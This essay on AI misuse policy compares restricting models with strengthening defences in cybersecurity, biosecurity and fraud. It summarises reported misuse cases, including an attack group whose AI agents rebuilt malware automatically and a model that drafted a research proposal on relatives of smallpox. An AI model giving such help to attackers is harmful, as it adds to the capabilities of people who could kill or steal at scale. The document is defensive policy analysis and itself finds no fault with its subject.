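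The open-weight lag gives another estimate of the buffer after Anthropic's warning. By the summer of 2026, people could privately run a model about as good at simulated network attacks as the best Claude model of November 2025, so the buffer for attacks of that standard lasted roughly eight months.

Anthropic also found no malicious use of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying. This may be evidence that their safeguards work. It also means attackers caused all the damage in the report's hacking cases with less capable models, so a defender who prepares only for the newest model would be unprepared for attacks like these.

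The range of attacker types doesn't show how common these attacks are, because Anthropic chose what to investigate and which cases to publish, and a single hacktivist is enough to put lone individuals on the list. Outsiders also can't tell whether later attackers copied the November group or had the same idea independently. If they copied it, the published warning may have helped some of them as well as the defenders.

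### Cybersecurity: finding flaws first

Fuzzers have already transformed the search for software flaws once. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to the systems they test. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. When the internet first allowed malicious software to spread by itself, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

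Defenders can gain a further advantage by getting new models before attackers do, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives them this early access. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants "important but insufficient", and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. These organisations often lack the staff to fix security flaws, even if someone else finds them all.

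Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and attackers can exploit this delay. In Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, an open-weight model turned published fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Organisations therefore have good reason to install fixes quickly, though doing so in haste has drawbacks too.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new methods of attack. The company had not first tried it on a small group of customers, and later promised to release such updates in stages. Staged releases catch more mistakes but leave some customers unprotected for longer. If AI finds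 many more flaws, software makers will have to send out more urgent updates, each with some risk of a similar failure.

Brundage and colleagues imagined a worse case, in which software makers stop a ransomware epidemic by having users' computers find infected machines and remove the ransomware. The countermeasure permanently disables millions of devices and disrupts heating and lighting around the world. Real defenders face a milder version of this trade-off whenever they decide how long to test a fix before installing it.

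Cryptography is an example of a long buffer. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently powerful quantum computer break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In August 2024, before anyone had built such a computer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first finished standards for encryption designed to withstand one.

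This is very close to what Toner recommends. The warning came from a researcher instead of a victim, and defenders had a replacement before attackers could use the method. But the replacement took thirty years, while open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. Organisations still had to install the new encryption after 2024, and switching cannot protect messages that attackers have already copied and may later learn to read.

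### Biology: checking orders and spotting outbreaks

A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene after an AI model has answered. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the customer learned from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it covers people whom no AI provider can monitor.

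Toner says governments should expand measures such as the DNA screening rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to get past the checks. Such trials would provide an independent measure of how often screening fails, which AI monitoring mostly lacks.

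Screening can miss some of the same threats that Anthropic's biology classifier can miss. A comparison with known sequences could miss newly designed toxins, which two of the scientists in Anthropic's cases were working on. Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to judge how risky new compounds are. A respected laboratory would probably pass a customer check, and a state weapons programme could make its own DNA. Screening is therefore most useful against individuals and small groups who have to buy what they need.

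Outbreak detection starts once a disease has begun to spread. Its great advantage is that health authorities do not need to know anyone's intentions. A deliberate release of chikungunya could look exactly like a natural outbreak, but patients would need the same care in both cases. Spending on detection therefore helps even if no attack occurs.

Detection limits the damage only if doctors can respond. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and preparing factories to produce vaccines quickly. She presents these as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about defence in this field, warning that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. No country has yet had to contain an epidemic that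 someone started with AI's help, so the case for these measures rests on experience with natural diseases.

### Fraud: banks, app shops and social media

Most fraud reaches its victim through a service run by a company other than the AI developer. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the best protections against fraudulent emails are filters that scan incoming messages, browsers that block malicious websites, and user training. These defences were developed to stop human fraudsters, and companies can strengthen them without restricting who may write an email.

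The Chinese dating studio shows why this can work better than monitoring the model. The evidence Anthropic lacked was in the apps' advertising and payments. Investigators at an app store or payment company could have asked the studio to prove that the people in the profiles existed.

Banks have a similar view of scams such as "Date Bait". A bank can notice several unconnected customers sending money to the same new account, and it can delay a large first payment while it warns the sender. Some victims will insist on paying, because the scammer has spent weeks gaining their trust. The bank will also delay many honest payments, since few transfers are fraudulent. But a mistake delays an innocent customer's payment by a few hours, which is much less serious than a lost account or a visit from the police.

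The covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi provides some evidence that such downstream controls work. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop it, but the operator said that social media companies soon removed many of the campaign's accounts, which they could do without knowing which AI model had written the material.

Brundage and colleagues use spam filters to explain why large platforms are good at limiting the damage from misuse. A filter that learns from millions of users protects each of them better than anything they could build themselves. The drawback is that people come to depend on a few very large companies, which gain more data and power in return.

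### Harm that nobody can repair

An epidemic cannot be reversed the way a bank can refund a payment. Toner accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may become permanent if it goes unchecked even for a short time, which would leave no chance to learn from a first mistake. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare ways to restrict abilities that strongly favour attackers, and name biotechnology as a possible case.

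Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online and the same physical defences apply. They also argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk lack a sound basis and can differ by orders of magnitude. Their reply works well for facts that anyone can look up, but it is less convincing for help that goes beyond them, such as the complete research proposal on relatives of smallpox that Claude Opus 5 drafted in an hour. If an ability could add substantially to what a dangerous person can do, even a delay of a few months may be worth large sacrifices.

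Less dramatic harms can be permanent too. Mexico can repair its tax authority's computers, but the thieves will still have the names and addresses they copied. Most of the useful steps to limit the damage from data theft have to come before the theft, such as storing less information or keeping it in separate systems.

### Whether defenders can move fast enough

Anthropic found that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders. In the past, a new way of detecting malware forced attackers to spend time building a replacement. GTG-20006's agents could build the replacement automatically. Some of the group's programs also froze the victim's security updates, so new detection methods never reached the infected computer. Anthropic adds that capable attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory". Despite the malware, Anthropic still found the group through the group's use of Claude.

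A difficulty here is that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. In their 2026 essay, they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for this. But a hospital that takes years to adopt AI for its paperwork may take just as long to adopt it for security, in which case slow adoption would protect jobs better than computer networks.

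The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If that criticism is right, defenders may be able to adopt new tools faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they will also face new dangers sooner. Toner does not promise that her strategy would work at that pace. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

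### Who pays for the defences

Restricting a model puts most of the burden on the company that built it and on its legitimate users. Mitigation moves much of the burden to possible victims, who neither built the model nor profit from it. Brundage and colleagues predicted that governments and large corporations would get new defences first, while small businesses, poorer states and individuals would have to wait. They also noted that people harmed by a data breach usually can't improve the security of the company that loses their data.

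Kapoor and Narayanan see the opposite unfairness. They argue that when a government restricts what an AI company may release, it burdens someone who has not committed the crime. Both complaints are reasonable. A school that has to hire a security expert hasn't committed a crime either, and it usually has less money than an AI company. If governments want to rely on mitigation, they will have to pay for some of it or require software makers to build protection into the products everyone uses.

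Mitigation is itself hard to carry out, which weakens the claim that it is the more realistic choice. A restriction needs the cooperation of a few companies, at least while only a few can build the most capable models. Mitigation depends on building resilience, which requires legislation, money and coordination between many agencies, followed by action from thousands of hospitals, banks and local governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing these things well and that its record on resilience so far is disappointing. They still prefer resilience because restrictions become harder to enforce as AI spreads, while better defences help wherever an attack comes from.

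### Why prediction needs monitoring

Prediction depends partly on monitoring, so the two are less separate than the argument's four steps suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people use AI, and call for policies to collect more evidence. Bernardi and colleagues begin their cycle by assessing risks, partly from records of how people use AI and reports of incidents. Providers hold much of that information, and forecasters would lose one of their best sources if providers stopped looking for malicious users.

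Better records could also ease what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but people may suffer harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence. A provider that reports the first few uses of a new method gives governments some evidence to act on before a disaster happens.

The choice is therefore one of emphasis, but it affects how a provider should run its monitoring. A company that only wants to remove offenders can just ban their accounts. One that also wants to help defenders has to work out which weaknesses the offenders exploited and tell the people who can fix them before others learn the method. Its success would depend less on the share of offenders it catches, because catching three early users of a new attack could protect thousands of organisations even if it missed thirty others.

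Forecasts from these records would still give too much weight to the kinds of misuse that providers can see. As more attackers run their own models, a provider could mistake their departure for a fall in misuse. Forecasters would need to compare the provider's records with evidence from hospitals, banks and police, who see the damage whichever model the attacker used.
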